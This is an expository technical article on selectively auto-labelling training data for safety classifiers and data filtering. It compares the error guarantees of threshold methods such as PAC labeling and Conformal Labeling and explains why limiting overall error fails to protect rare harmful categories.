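# Selective automatic labelling of training data and its error guarantees for rare harmful categories

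## Labelling a training set partly by machine

In selective automatic labelling, a model labels the examples it is highly confident about and people label the rest. A label is a short verdict on one example, such as "harmful" or "harmless" for a web page. People also check a random sample of the examples to determine how confident the model must be for its label to be kept, and to calculate a statistical upper limit on the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset. Most work on such limits dates from the 2020s, although the idea of a classifier that may decline to answer is much older.

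### What the labels are for

One main reason AI developers label harmful content is to train a safety classifier, a model that flags harmful user messages and chatbot answers. The Polish classifier in *Bielik Guard* (2026) uses a dataset of roughly 6,900 texts that people sorted into categories such as self-harm, hate and crime. A text belongs to a category if at least 60% of the annotators put it there. Models can also supply the labels. For *ExpGuard* (2026), a moderation classifier for specialised fields such as finance, three large language models assigned each text to one of 13 harm categories or to a harmless one. The developers chose models from different companies to make it less likely that all three would misread the same technical term.

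The other job is to filter the text a language model trains on. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran a safety classifier over about 500 million documents. It scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and documents scoring 3 or more made up 5.5% of the text. The team trained one language model without those documents, and others with the documents left in and short moral reflections added. Such filters depend on good labels. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that randomly flipping a share of the labels made filtering substantially worse.

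At one document a minute, a person would need 8.3 million hours, or more than 4,000 years of full-time work, to read 500 million documents. Even a large model can cost too much at that scale. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes how the developers of LilMoo, a small Hindi language model, used a model with 32 billion parameters to rate 320,000 random documents for toxicity and educational value. They then trained a much cheaper classifier on the ratings and used it to filter the full corpus. Pinterest uses a language model to help measure, every day, how much of what its users see breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model labels content about 15 times faster than human reviewers and at less than a tenth of the cost. These are the company's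 own figures, and people there still label a reference set to check the model.

An obvious way to reduce hand labelling is to have a model label the whole dataset. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes this approach for the instruction data of Apertus, an open Swiss language model. Volunteers labelled a representative subset, the developers used those labels to compare and calibrate several classifiers, and the chosen classifier then labelled the complete dataset. Checking a classifier against human labels in this way measures its overall quality, but the classifier still labels the doubtful cases as well as the easy ones.

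The accuracy of automatic labelling varies by task. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, cite accuracies from 48% to 94% that Microsoft reported in 2024 for automatic labelling on its Azure platform. Newer models have since replaced those and probably do better, but a developer still cannot know the accuracy on a new task without checking. When the harmful category is rare, even a small error rate can make a large share of the flags wrong. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of content breaks the rules and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless content, so about half of what it flags is harmless.

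### The basic loop

Selective labelling keeps a machine's label only where a human check supports it. In its simplest form the procedure has six steps.

1. The developers gather the pool, which is the full collection of unlabelled examples.
2. A model gives every example in the pool a label and a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the label is more likely to be correct.
3. The developers draw a validation sample at random from the pool, and human experts label it. The method treats these reference labels as correct. Some papers call this sample the calibration set.
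4. The developers compare the model's labels with the reference labels and set a threshold on the confidence score. They look for the lowest threshold at which the estimated error, plus a margin for chance, stays within the limit they have chosen.
5. Examples with scores above the threshold keep the model's label, now an auto-label that no person reviews. The share of the pool that receives auto-labels is the coverage.
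6. Everything else goes to a human or to a stronger model. This is escalation.

The confidence score can be the highest of the probabilities that many classifiers compute for the possible labels. A language model can also state in words how likely its answer is to be right, as in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026). Such scores are often too high or too low, but the error guarantees in that paper and in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) do not require them to be accurate. A bad score does lower coverage. If wrong labels occur at every level of confidence, only a very high threshold keeps enough of them out, and people have to label most of the pool.

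The random draw in the third step is necessary. Huang and colleagues point out that a random sample resembles the rest of the pool, so error rates measured on the sample also apply to the rest. This would not hold for textbook cases that a safety team picked by hand, however carefully the team labelled them.

Many systems repeat the loop in rounds, training the model as they go. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version modelled on commercial services. People label a small first batch, and a model trains on it. The system finds a threshold, accepts the model's labels for examples that score above it, and removes those examples from the pool. It also removes the validation examples that score above the threshold, so that the validation sample still matches the remaining pool. The system then picks another batch that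 should help the next model, people label it, and a new round begins. The auto-labels are never added to the training data for the next round, so the next model does not learn from the previous model's mistakes.

Disagreement between two sets of labels can replace a confidence score. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a content-labelling model, compared two sets of labels for the same content and reviewed only the mismatches by hand. This saves much reading, but reviewers never see items that both sets mislabelled in the same way.

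### Origins in the reject option

The threshold comes from research on pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described a rule for a system that may refuse to classify a pattern. The system refuses whenever the most probable class has a probability below a chosen number *t*. For any given error rate, this rule refuses the fewest patterns. Dalitz notes in *kNN Confidence and Rejection* that Chow assumed all the classes and their probabilities are known beforehand. The error rate can then be calculated from the share of refusals at each threshold, without checking any labels. A model's confidence score is only an estimate of such a probability, often a poor one, so developers use the validation sample to estimate the error rate instead.

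Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, survey the work that followed and identify two reasons for a model to abstain. The first is ambiguity, where the model cannot find the right answer for some kinds of input, for instance because harmful and harmless examples look alike in the features it uses. The second is novelty, where an input differs too much from anything in the training data. A threshold on the model's own confidence mainly deals with ambiguity.

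El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field much of its present vocabulary. They defined a selective classifier as a pair of functions: *f* assigns a label to an input, and *g* gives the probability of accepting that label. Coverage is the average value of *g* over the input distribution. Risk is the average loss on accepted inputs, which for right-or-wrong labels is the share of accepted labels that are wrong. A user might limit risk to 2% and ask for the greatest coverage a learning system can achieve within that limit.

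Attempts to label training data by machine are about as old as Chow's rule, and Vishwakarma and colleagues trace them to Fralick's 1967 work on training without a teacher. The best-known commercial version is SageMaker Ground Truth, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to AWS's *Automate data labeling*, the service sends a random sample to human workers, trains and validates a model on their answers, sets a confidence threshold, sends items that score below it back to people, and repeats the process. For text and image classification, it looks for a threshold at which it expects at least 95% of the auto-labels to match human labels, a figure customers cannot change. Amazon closed the service and its crowdsourcing marketplace, Mechanical Turk, to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can keep using both, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the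 original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

### How it differs from active learning and selective classification

AWS calls its loop "active learning", which can cause confusion. Active learning produces a model by having people label the examples that will teach it the most. Selective classification also produces a model, one that may abstain on future inputs. Selective automatic labelling produces a dataset in which every example in the pool has a label, and the developers may discard the labelling model.

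Vishwakarma and colleagues show the difference with an artificial dataset. The points lie on two concentric circles, one for each label, and the only available models are straight lines. No line can separate the circles, so active learning ends with a model that mislabels about half the points. Adding a confidence threshold to that model reduces the errors but leaves about three quarters of the points unlabelled. The round-by-round loop labels almost all of them with less than 1% error, because a line can still cut off a slice of the outer circle in which every point has the same label. After the loop accepts that slice, a different line can label part of what remains. A series of poor models can therefore produce a good dataset, provided that the validation sample is large enough to show where each model can be trusted.

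The scope of the guarantee also changes. El-Yaniv and Wiener define risk over a distribution, which includes inputs nobody has seen yet. Candès and colleagues treat the pool as fixed, so the only randomness comes from the labelling procedure, mainly from the random choice of examples for people to check. Their guarantee covers the labels in that pool, but not any model later trained on them. Wrong labels can still do harm for a long time, because datasets tend to stay in use longer than models. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was still a standard benchmark fifteen years after its creation.

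### A pool of one million documents

Suppose a pool of 1,000,000 documents contains 1,000 harmful ones, so the prevalence of the harmful category, its share of the pool, is 0.1%. The model gives low confidence scores to 10,000 documents, including 900 of the harmful ones, and people label all 10,000. The other 990,000 documents score above the threshold and the model labels them harmless, so coverage is 99%. Among them are 100 disguised examples, which are harmful documents that someone wrote or altered to look harmless to the labeller.

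| | Documents | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated to people | 10,000 | 900 | 9,100 |
| Auto-labelled harmless | 990,000 | 100 | 989,900 |
| Whole pool | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

These figures hold only if people label every escalated document correctly. They also exclude the validation sample. Its size is chosen separately and can affect the cost more than escalation does. Ground Truth uses 10% of the dataset for validation when the dataset has more than 5,000 items. For this pool that would be 100,000 documents, ten times the number escalated because of low model scores.

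With escalation, people find 90% of the harmful documents in about 170 hours, at a minute per document, whereas reviewing the whole pool would take nearly 17,000. A random selection of 10,000 documents would take as long to review but contain only about ten harmful ones. Only 100 labels in the finished dataset are wrong, or 0.01%, but those 100 documents are a tenth of the harmful category. Overall accuracy is a weak test at this prevalence because a model that called every document harmless would be right 99.9% of the time, far above the 95% target in Ground Truth.

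The disguise keeps the confidence scores of the 100 documents high, so they are not sent to people for labelling. Hendrickx and colleagues treat inputs built to mislead a classifier as a kind of novelty, which a separate filter might catch before the model labels anything. But a document that closely imitates ordinary harmless text gives such a filter little to detect. Candès and colleagues consider an extreme case of the same problem, in which a model is always wrong with high confidence on one group of examples and always right with low confidence on another. Their procedure then uses its expert labels on the second group, where the model makes no mistakes.

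## Which error rate the guarantee limits

The 100 disguised documents in the example are 0.01% of the pool but 10% of the harmful category. Both figures are error rates, and a limit on one can barely restrict the other. Most methods for selective labelling limit a rate that counts all wrong labels equally. That rate can stay very low even when the labeller misses every document in a rare category.

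### Five ways to count the same mistakes

Let *N* be the number of documents in the pool and *H* the number that are truly harmful. In the finished dataset, *M* harmful documents are labelled "harmless" (misses) and *F* harmless documents are labelled "harmful" (false alarms). The model supplied *A* of the labels, and *W* of those are wrong. *L* is the number of documents labelled "harmless", whether by a person or the model.

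| Error rate | Formula | Running example | Labeller that calls everything harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset error | (*M* + *F*) / *N* | 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01% | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Accepted-label error | *W* / *A* | 100 / 990,000 = 0.0101% | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Miss rate | *M* / *H* | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | 1,000 / 1,000 = 100% |
| False alarm rate | *F* / (*N* − *H*) | 0 / 999,000 = 0% | 0 / 999,000 = 0% |
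| False omission rate | *M* / *L* | 100 / 999,100 = 0.01% | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |

The false omission rate is the share of items labelled harmless that are actually harmful. It matters to developers who filter training data because it gives the concentration of harmful text left after filtering. But it is low whenever the category is rare. Even with no filter, it equals the prevalence, which is 0.1% here.

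The miss rate is the only one of the five that is high in the example. It is also the only one that divides by the number of harmful documents, so the 999,000 harmless ones cannot dilute it. The following identity connects it to the dataset error:

dataset error = prevalence × miss rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

If 0.1% of the examples in a dataset are harmful, missing all of them instead of none adds only 0.1 percentage points to the dataset error.

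*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) also points out that, for scarce classes in general, a small overall error does not imply a small error within each class. It sets an error limit for each of two classes and looks for the classifier that abstains least often while meeting both limits. Without abstention, the two errors trade off against each other, and there may be no classifier that meets both limits. For instance, a labeller that called every document harmful would have a miss rate of 0% and a false alarm rate of 100%.

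In Kalan and colleagues' formulation, abstaining on an example does not count as an error. The miss rate in the table likewise counts the 900 harmful documents that went to people as caught, so its 10% figure describes the finished dataset. Kalan and colleagues also mention an older formulation, by Hanczar and Dougherty (2008), which limits errors only among the examples the classifier labels. Counted that way, the miss rate in the running example is 100%, because the model auto-labelled 100 harmful documents and got every one wrong.

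### A labeller that calls everything harmless

The labeller in the last column of the table needs no model. Its dataset error is 0.1%, so it is within the limit if the developers set the tolerance (the maximum error they accept) at 1%. In a pool of a million documents, that tolerance permits 10,000 wrong labels, ten times the number of harmful documents. The labeller could miss every harmful document, raise 9,000 false alarms, and still be within the limit.

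A second labeller that finds all 1,000 harmful documents but also flags 1,000 harmless ones by mistake has the same dataset error of 0.1%. This labeller is very good for safety work, although people may want to check its flags, while the first is useless. A limit on dataset error therefore cannot distinguish between them.

A loose tolerance can do damage even though the actual error could turn out much lower, because these methods are built to use the tolerance up. Every auto-label they accept saves money. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") labeling, the method of Candès and colleagues, people label the documents from the point where the estimated limit on the error first exceeds the tolerance. If the limit never exceeds it, people label only the validation sample. With a tolerance of 1% and a large enough validation sample, the method would accept all of the always-harmless labeller's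 labels, and the escalation that found 900 harmful documents in the running example would not take place.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, build the same incentive into a system with three sources of labels: a fast language model, a slower one that reasons at length, and people. Their method minimises the cost of labelling while keeping the overall error within the tolerance. On a set of mathematics problems, it cut that cost by 78.51% with the error below 5%. Minimising cost in this way is sensible if all mistakes are about equally serious. When the serious mistakes are a small fraction of the possible ones, the cheapest division of work may well make all of them and still keep the overall error within the tolerance.

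### Mistakes among the auto-labels

Dataset error can also hide a poor model behind good human work. If people label every escalated document correctly, all the wrong labels are auto-labels, and

dataset error = coverage × accepted-label error

The correct human labels in the rest of the dataset make the overall error rate lower than the error rate among the auto-labels. A dataset error of 1% means that 5% of the auto-labels are wrong if coverage is 20%, and 20% of them are wrong if coverage is 5%.

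Huang and colleagues designed Conformal Labeling to limit the accepted-label error instead. They compare it with PAC labeling but call the comparison informal, because the two methods limit different rates. One test used CLIP, an image model that mislabels about 40% of the ImageNet photographs. With PAC labeling, on average 12.94% of the accepted labels were wrong at a tolerance of 5%, and 18.51% at a tolerance of 10%. In a second test, the language model Qwen3-32B answered MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and 6.93% and 11.90% of the accepted labels were wrong at the same two tolerances.

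PAC labeling did not break its guarantee in these tests. In the first case, the published figures imply that it labelled about 37% of the dataset. With 12.94% of those labels wrong, the error over the whole dataset is about 4.8%, just inside the tolerance. For the same model and a 5% target, Conformal Labeling kept the error among accepted labels to 4.96%, but it labelled much less, accepting 25.58% of CLIP's correct labels compared with 54.30% for PAC labeling.

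The appropriate rate depends on how the dataset will be used. If a classifier will train on all of it, the dataset error describes the training data. Developers who train on the auto-labels alone, or use them to evaluate a model, need the accepted-label error. The dataset error also relies more heavily on the assumption that people make no mistakes. If people mislabel 1% of the 10,000 escalated documents in the running example, they add another 100 wrong labels that the guarantee doesn't include, which doubles the true total.

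For a rare category, the choice of rate makes little difference. Coverage in the running example is 99%, so the two rates are nearly equal, and the always-harmless labeller scores 0.1% on both. Limiting the accepted-label error can expose a weak model that labels a small part of the pool, but not a few hundred missed documents among almost a million correct auto-labels. Huang and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem on MMLU, where the accepted-label error on the machine learning questions was above the target even though the overall rate was under control.

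### A limit for this dataset or for the average one

Two guarantees can set the same limit on the same error rate and still differ in strength. The validation sample is random, and an unlucky draw can make a model look better than it is. A guarantee can ensure that such draws rarely lead to an error rate above the limit, or only that the error rate stays within the limit on average across draws.

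The guarantee of Candès and colleagues is of the first sort. With a tolerance *ε* and a failure probability *α*, it has the form

P(dataset error ≤ *ε*) ≥ 1 − *α*

If *α* is 5% and a team labelled the same pool many times, each time with a new random sample, the dataset error would exceed *ε* in at most 5% of the runs. In 1,000 runs on ImageNet with a tolerance of 5%, the dataset error was at most 4.73% in 95% of the runs. On three text datasets, the corresponding figures were between 3.80% and 4.57%. The guarantee of Zeng and colleagues also holds with high probability, but it limits the expected error on the distribution the documents come from. This expected error should be close to the error in the pool itself if the pool has a million documents, but the two can differ noticeably if it has a few hundred.

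Conformal Labeling gives the second kind of guarantee. It keeps the accepted-label error at or below the target on average over new draws of both the validation sample and the documents to be labelled. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who labels a dataset once may therefore get an error above the target. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times on MMLU with a target of 10% and recorded the accepted-label error of each run.

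| Validation sample | Runs above the 10% target | Error that 90% of runs did not exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 42.2% | 21.4% |
| 50 examples | 44.5% | 15.7% |
| 100 examples | 46.0% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 examples | 48.3% | 11.4% |

With a larger validation sample, the error rate exceeds the target by less, but no less often. The average error rate is just under the target, so even as results cluster more tightly around that average, about half of them still exceed the target. This may be acceptable for a common error, since a team that wanted 10% and got 11.4% is only slightly worse off.

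Small validation samples can make the average more misleading. In a test on hard mathematics problems with a target of 3% and only 10 validation examples, 8.60% of the runs exceeded the target. But the method accepted only 0.40% of the correct labels on average, so most runs probably accepted nothing. A run without auto-labels counts as having zero error, which lowers the average.

A limit on the average error rate does little on its own to restrict the error in any single run. By Markov's inequality, an error rate that averages at most 10% can reach 20% or more in up to half of the runs, and 50% or more in up to a fifth. In the running example, if a method made no mistakes in nine runs out of ten and labelled everything harmless in the tenth, its average dataset error would be 0.01%, the same as in the table, but one team in ten would lose the entire harmful category. A limit that holds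 with 95% probability would rule this method out, but would still allow one that failed as badly in one run out of twenty, because it doesn't restrict the error in the remaining 5% of runs.

Statisticians have long made the same distinction when they test many hypotheses at once. A wrong auto-label corresponds to a false positive, and the accepted-label error corresponds to the share of positives that are false. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) describes several criteria, the strictest of which limits the probability of even one false positive. This would also protect the harmful category, because if no auto-labels are wrong, no harmful document among them has been missed. But with 990,000 auto-labels, hardly any model could meet it. Conformal Labeling adapts a more lenient criterion, the "false discovery rate", which is the expected share of positives that are false.

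Song, Jin and Candès (2026) object in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* that controlling the error rate on average gives no guarantee for the dataset at hand, and that the user must fix the target in advance. A user who sees few acceptances at 5% and then switches to 10% loses the guarantee. The paper instead gives an upper bound on the actual share of wrong selections that holds at every threshold at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%, so the user can look at the results before picking a threshold. Song and colleagues apply the bound to outlier detection and drug discovery, not to labelling. It would give a labelling team a firmer guarantee about its own dataset, but the guarantee would still cover the share of wrong labels among the accepted ones, not the share of harmful documents missed.

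### An expected ratio and a ratio of expectations

Averages of the accepted-label error involve one more choice. Both *W*, the number of wrong auto-labels, and *A*, the number of auto-labels, vary from run to run. Writing E for the average over runs, one can limit either of two quantities:

- the expected ratio, E[*W* / *A*], with the ratio set to zero when *A* is zero
- the ratio of expectations, E[*W*] / E[*A*]

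The expected ratio weights all runs equally, while the ratio of expectations weights all auto-labels equally. Suppose a method accepts 100 labels in half of its runs, all of them correct, and 9,900 labels in the other half, of which 990 are wrong. The expected ratio is 5%, the average of the 0% and 10% error rates in the two kinds of run. The ratio of expectations is 9.9%, because 990 of every 10,000 labels are wrong overall. If the small runs had the 10% error rate and the large runs had no errors, the expected ratio would be the larger of the two.

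Conformal Labeling limits the expected ratio. Older work on selective classification mostly limits the ratio of expectations, which statisticians call the marginal rate. Huang and colleagues prefer the expected ratio because the marginal rate does not control how *W* and *A* vary together. They also repeat an objection from the multiple-testing literature that if all of a model's labels are wrong, *W* equals *A* in every run, so the marginal rate is 100% for any method that ever accepts a label. In that case, the expected ratio is the probability that the method accepts any labels, which a cautious method can keep low.

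The two quantities are close when the validation sample and the pool are both large, because *W* and *A* then vary little relative to their size. They can differ a lot when a method accepts few labels. In one test by Huang and colleagues, on 421 mathematics problems, an older method that limits the marginal rate accepted only 1.16% of the labels, or about five. Its error rate among accepted labels averaged 11.32%, against a target of 5%. With five labels, a single mistake gives an error rate of 20%. Huang and colleagues had also allowed the method a 20% chance of failure, so the result does not contradict its guarantee.

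When labelling proceeds in rounds, every round can meet a limit on the expected ratio while the combined labels exceed it. Suppose the method above, which has an expected ratio of 5%, is followed by a second round that accepts 9,900 labels whenever the first accepted 100, and 100 whenever the first accepted 9,900. As before, 990 labels in the large batch are wrong and none in the small one. Each round has an expected ratio of 5%, but every run ends with 990 wrong labels out of 10,000, or 9.9%. When Huang and colleagues used their selection rule in a round-by-round loop on images of handwritten digits, the error was 5.61% against a target of 5%. They give two possible reasons, which are this property of the expected ratio and the chance that later rounds may break the assumption that the validation sample resembles the remaining pool.

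None of this gives a rare category more weight. Both ratios have all auto-labels in the denominator, and a harmful document that the model labels harmless counts no more than any other mistake.

### What a smaller tolerance would have to be

A developer who wants to protect the harmful category can simply lower the tolerance, and in principle this works. Misses are part of the dataset error, so their number can never exceed the total number of errors. It follows that

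miss rate ≤ dataset error / prevalence

If the dataset error is within its tolerance with 95% probability, the limit this implies for the miss rate also holds with 95% probability. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the tolerances give the following limits on the miss rate.

| Tolerance for dataset error | Wrong labels permitted in the pool | Highest miss rate permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 100% |
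| 1% | 10,000 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1% |

Any tolerance of 0.1% or more gives no protection, because a labeller that marks everything harmless meets it. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 10%, the developer would need a tolerance of 0.01%. Candès and colleagues use 5% for their main tests on text and images, which is 500 times too loose, and the 1% that Huang and colleagues try in one experiment is still 100 times too loose.

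The conversion also depends on the prevalence, which the developer does not know before labelling. If the pool contained only 500 harmful documents instead of 1,000, a tolerance of 0.01% would permit a miss rate of 20%. To choose a safe tolerance, the developer therefore needs a lower bound on the prevalence, which has to come from human labels. Confirming such a small error rate also takes a very large validation sample.

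A tolerance this strict also restricts false alarms. The second labeller above, which finds every harmful document but wrongly flags 1,000 harmless ones, makes ten times as many errors as a tolerance of 0.01% allows, so the method would have to send most of those 1,000 documents to people. Candès and colleagues let the user decide what counts as an error, so a developer could count only misses. The tolerance would still have to be 0.01% of the pool to limit misses to 100, a tenth of the category. Limiting the miss rate directly would avoid having to convert it into a share of the pool, but it requires a validation sample with enough harmful documents.

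## How a threshold is set from a human-checked sample

A team has to choose a threshold on the confidence score, whichever error rate it wants to limit. A small validation sample contains few mistakes, so the measured error at any threshold may be far from the true error. A team that tries many thresholds on the same sample will also probably find one that looks safe by luck. Four published methods handle these problems differently: selection with guaranteed risk (2017), threshold-based auto-labeling (2023), PAC labeling (2025) and Conformal Labeling (2025).

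### Ten checked documents

A very small validation sample can show how the methods work. Suppose experts check ten random documents and find that the model mislabelled three. The table lists these documents from the most to the least confident label.

| Rank | Confidence score | Model's label | Error among the labels down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0% |
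| 3 | 0.95 | right | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 0% |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 0% |
| 6 | 0.81 | wrong | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.66 | right | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.58 | wrong | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.51 | wrong | 30.0% |

The team tolerates an error of 25%. Some methods also require an accepted chance that the guarantee fails, which the team sets at 20%. Both figures are looser than anyone would choose in practice, because ten documents cannot support tighter ones.

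The simplest rule is to accept everything down to rank 9, where the measured error is still under 25%. But two mistakes in nine labels are weak evidence that the true error is under 25%. If the true error were 40%, a sample of nine would still contain two or fewer mistakes 23% of the time. When Huang and colleagues tried this rule on several tasks, it often kept the error within the target, but on one set of hard mathematics problems the accepted labels averaged 5.95% error against a target of 5%.

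### Selection with guaranteed risk

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) replace the measured error with an upper bound on the true error. Their method, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), takes a trained classifier and limits the error rate among its accepted labels.

1. Sort the validation examples by confidence and use the score of the middle one as a trial threshold.
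2. Count the *n* examples at or above the threshold and the *k* wrong labels among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound *b* on the true error of labels above the threshold.
4. If *b* is below the tolerance, try a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Each trial halves the remaining range, so a sample of 5,000 needs 13 trials.

The bound comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of mistakes in *n* independent checks. With a failure probability *α* and *s* trials, *b* is the solution of

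Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = *α* / *s*, summed over *j* = 0, 1, …, *k*

The left side is the chance of seeing *k* or fewer mistakes if the true error is *b*. Any larger error would make a result this good less likely than *α* / *s*, so the method rules it out. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that no bound for this setting is tighter, whereas simpler formulas such as Hoeffding's inequality approximate it.

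Dividing by *s* corrects for trying several thresholds. If each of the *s* bounds fails with probability at most *α* / *s*, the chance that any of them fails is at most *α*. So with probability at least 1 − *α*, the true error is within the bound at every threshold tried. The theorem assumes that the validation examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the classifier will work. The confidence score can be any score that ranks the examples.

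The published proof is a sketch, and one step looks incomplete. The proof treats each trial threshold as fixed in advance, but every threshold after the first depends on earlier results from the same sample. A stricter correction would cover all the thresholds the search could have reached, which would make the bounds somewhat wider.

With ten documents there are four trials, so each bound may fail with probability 20% / 4 = 5%. The first trial accepts the top five documents. None of their labels is wrong, but the bound is 45.1%, well above the 25% tolerance. The search then raises the threshold to accept three documents, then two, then one. With fewer labels to check each time, the bound rises to 63.2%, 77.6% and 95%. SGR ends with a threshold that accepts one of the ten documents and reports a bound of 95%. The guarantee holds for the reported bound, which may be far above the tolerance,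 so a team has to check that bound before accepting any labels.

The method does much better with thousands of examples. In an early test, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to an image classifier that was right on 93.54% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold, another 5,000 to test it, and a failure probability of 0.1%. With a target error of 1%, the classifier accepted 78.56% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it accepted 95.96% and got 4.86% wrong. On ImageNet, they could guarantee an error of at most 2% while accepting almost 60% of the images, although an answer counted as right if the true class was among the model's top five predictions.

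### Threshold-based auto-labeling

SGR assumes that the classifier is finished before anyone checks the sample. The loop that Vishwakarma and colleagues analyse trains a new model in every round, so each round needs its own threshold.

In every round, the procedure takes the scores of the remaining validation examples as candidate thresholds. It discards those with too few validation examples above them, because an error measured on a handful of labels is unreliable. From the rest it chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

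measured error + *C* × *σ* ≤ *ε*

Here *ε* is the tolerance, *σ* is the estimated standard deviation of the measured error, and *C* sets the size of the safety margin. Vishwakarma and colleagues use *C* = 0.25 in their main experiments. For the ten documents, the measured error plus the margin is 25.7% at rank 9, just over the tolerance, and 15.4% at rank 8. The procedure accepts everything down to rank 8, if the minimum number of validation examples is met.

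Their theorem limits the error among all the auto-labels from all rounds together. With a stated probability, this error is at most the sum of three parts:

- the error measured on the validation sample, averaged over the rounds with more weight on rounds that labelled more
- an allowance for the limited size of the validation sample and for the flexibility of the models
- an allowance for the limited number of auto-labels, whose error can differ by chance from the error of the distribution they come from

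Flexibility matters because the loop produces the model, so nobody knows beforehand which model the bound will have to cover. The theorem therefore holds for every model the system could have trained, at every threshold. The allowance for flexibility depends on how well these combinations of model and threshold could fit random labels, a quantity called Rademacher complexity. This allowance is small for simple models, even if they cannot learn the task fully. It also depends on the smallest share of the remaining data that any round accepts. If that share falls from all of the data to a tenth, part of the allowance becomes a hundred times larger.

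The allowance for the validation sample is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample's size, so halving the allowance takes four times as many labels. Reducing it to about *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε*² validation labels per round. For a tolerance of 1%, that is 10,000 labels, before any constant factors.

Vishwakarma and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that better mathematical analysis could not remove this need. If the validation sample is smaller than a constant times *σ*²/*ε*², where *σ*² here is the variance of a single label's error, then with probability at least one quarter the true error exceeds the measured error by more than *ε*. The two results match, up to logarithmic factors, as long as *σ*² is not small. When each label is either right or wrong and mistakes are rare, *σ*² is roughly the error rate. If that rate is close to *ε*, the lower bound only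 requires a sample of the order of 1/*ε*, so it does not rule out methods that need far fewer labels when the model is very accurate.

The 2023 experiments show how much the validation sample and the margin matter. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, the system could use up to 10,000 human labels for training, and the tolerance was 10%.

| Validation labels | Error without margin | Coverage without margin | Error with margin | Coverage with margin |
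|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | – | 0% | – | 0% |
| 4,000 | 13.88% | 0.72% | 10.50% | 0.47% |
| 6,000 | 14.18% | 17.29% | 10.61% | 10.16% |
| 8,000 | 13.97% | 36.36% | 9.90% | 25.84% |
| 10,000 | 13.42% | 43.79% | 8.97% | 32.19% |

With 2,000 validation labels, the system accepted no automatic labels. It set a separate threshold for each class in these tests and had only about ten validation labels for each of the 200 classes, which is probably why no threshold qualified. Without the margin, the error exceeded the tolerance whenever the system accepted any labels. With the margin, the average error fell below 10% only when there were at least 8,000 validation labels. Even with 10,000, people would have had to label about two thirds of the pool.

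Sorting film reviews into positive and negative was easier. With 1,000 validation labels and a tolerance of 5%, the system labelled 70.28% of the reviews with an error of 1.64% when it used the margin. Without the margin, it labelled 92.89% with an error of 4.67%. The margin therefore reduced coverage by more than a fifth on this task, and the team did not need it to stay within the tolerance.

The margin in these tests, a quarter of a standard deviation, is also much less demanding than the theorem's allowance. That allowance has to cover every possible model, and in a test on artificial data the worst error over 25 runs was well below it. Huang and colleagues point out, about a later version of the procedure, that a margin like the one in these tests gives no guarantee. A team that runs the practical procedure therefore relies on experience that the margin is usually enough. It would need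 many more validation labels to get the theorem's protection.

### PAC labeling

Candès and colleagues need no correction for multiple thresholds because their method limits the dataset error, which changes more simply than the accepted-label error as the threshold moves.

When a team lowers the threshold, it accepts more labels, so the number of wrong auto-labels in the pool can't fall. The pool stays the same size, so the dataset error can't fall either. The accepted-label error can rise or fall because its denominator, the number of accepted labels, also grows. The upper bounds for the ten documents show the same difference.

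| Accept down to rank | SGR's bound on the accepted-label error | PAC labeling's bound on the dataset error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 45.1% | 14.9% |
| 6 | 58.2% | 27.1% |
| 8 | 47.1% | 27.1% |
| 9 | 55.0% | 38.1% |
| 10 | 60.7% | 48.4% |

Both columns use the binomial bound. In the right-hand column, a document counts as a mistake if its label is wrong and the threshold would accept it, and the method divides the number of mistakes by all ten documents. Each of these bounds may fail with the full probability of 20%, compared with 5% for SGR. PAC labeling moves down the list until the bound first exceeds the tolerance, at rank 6. It accepts labels with scores above 0.81 and sends the rest to experts.

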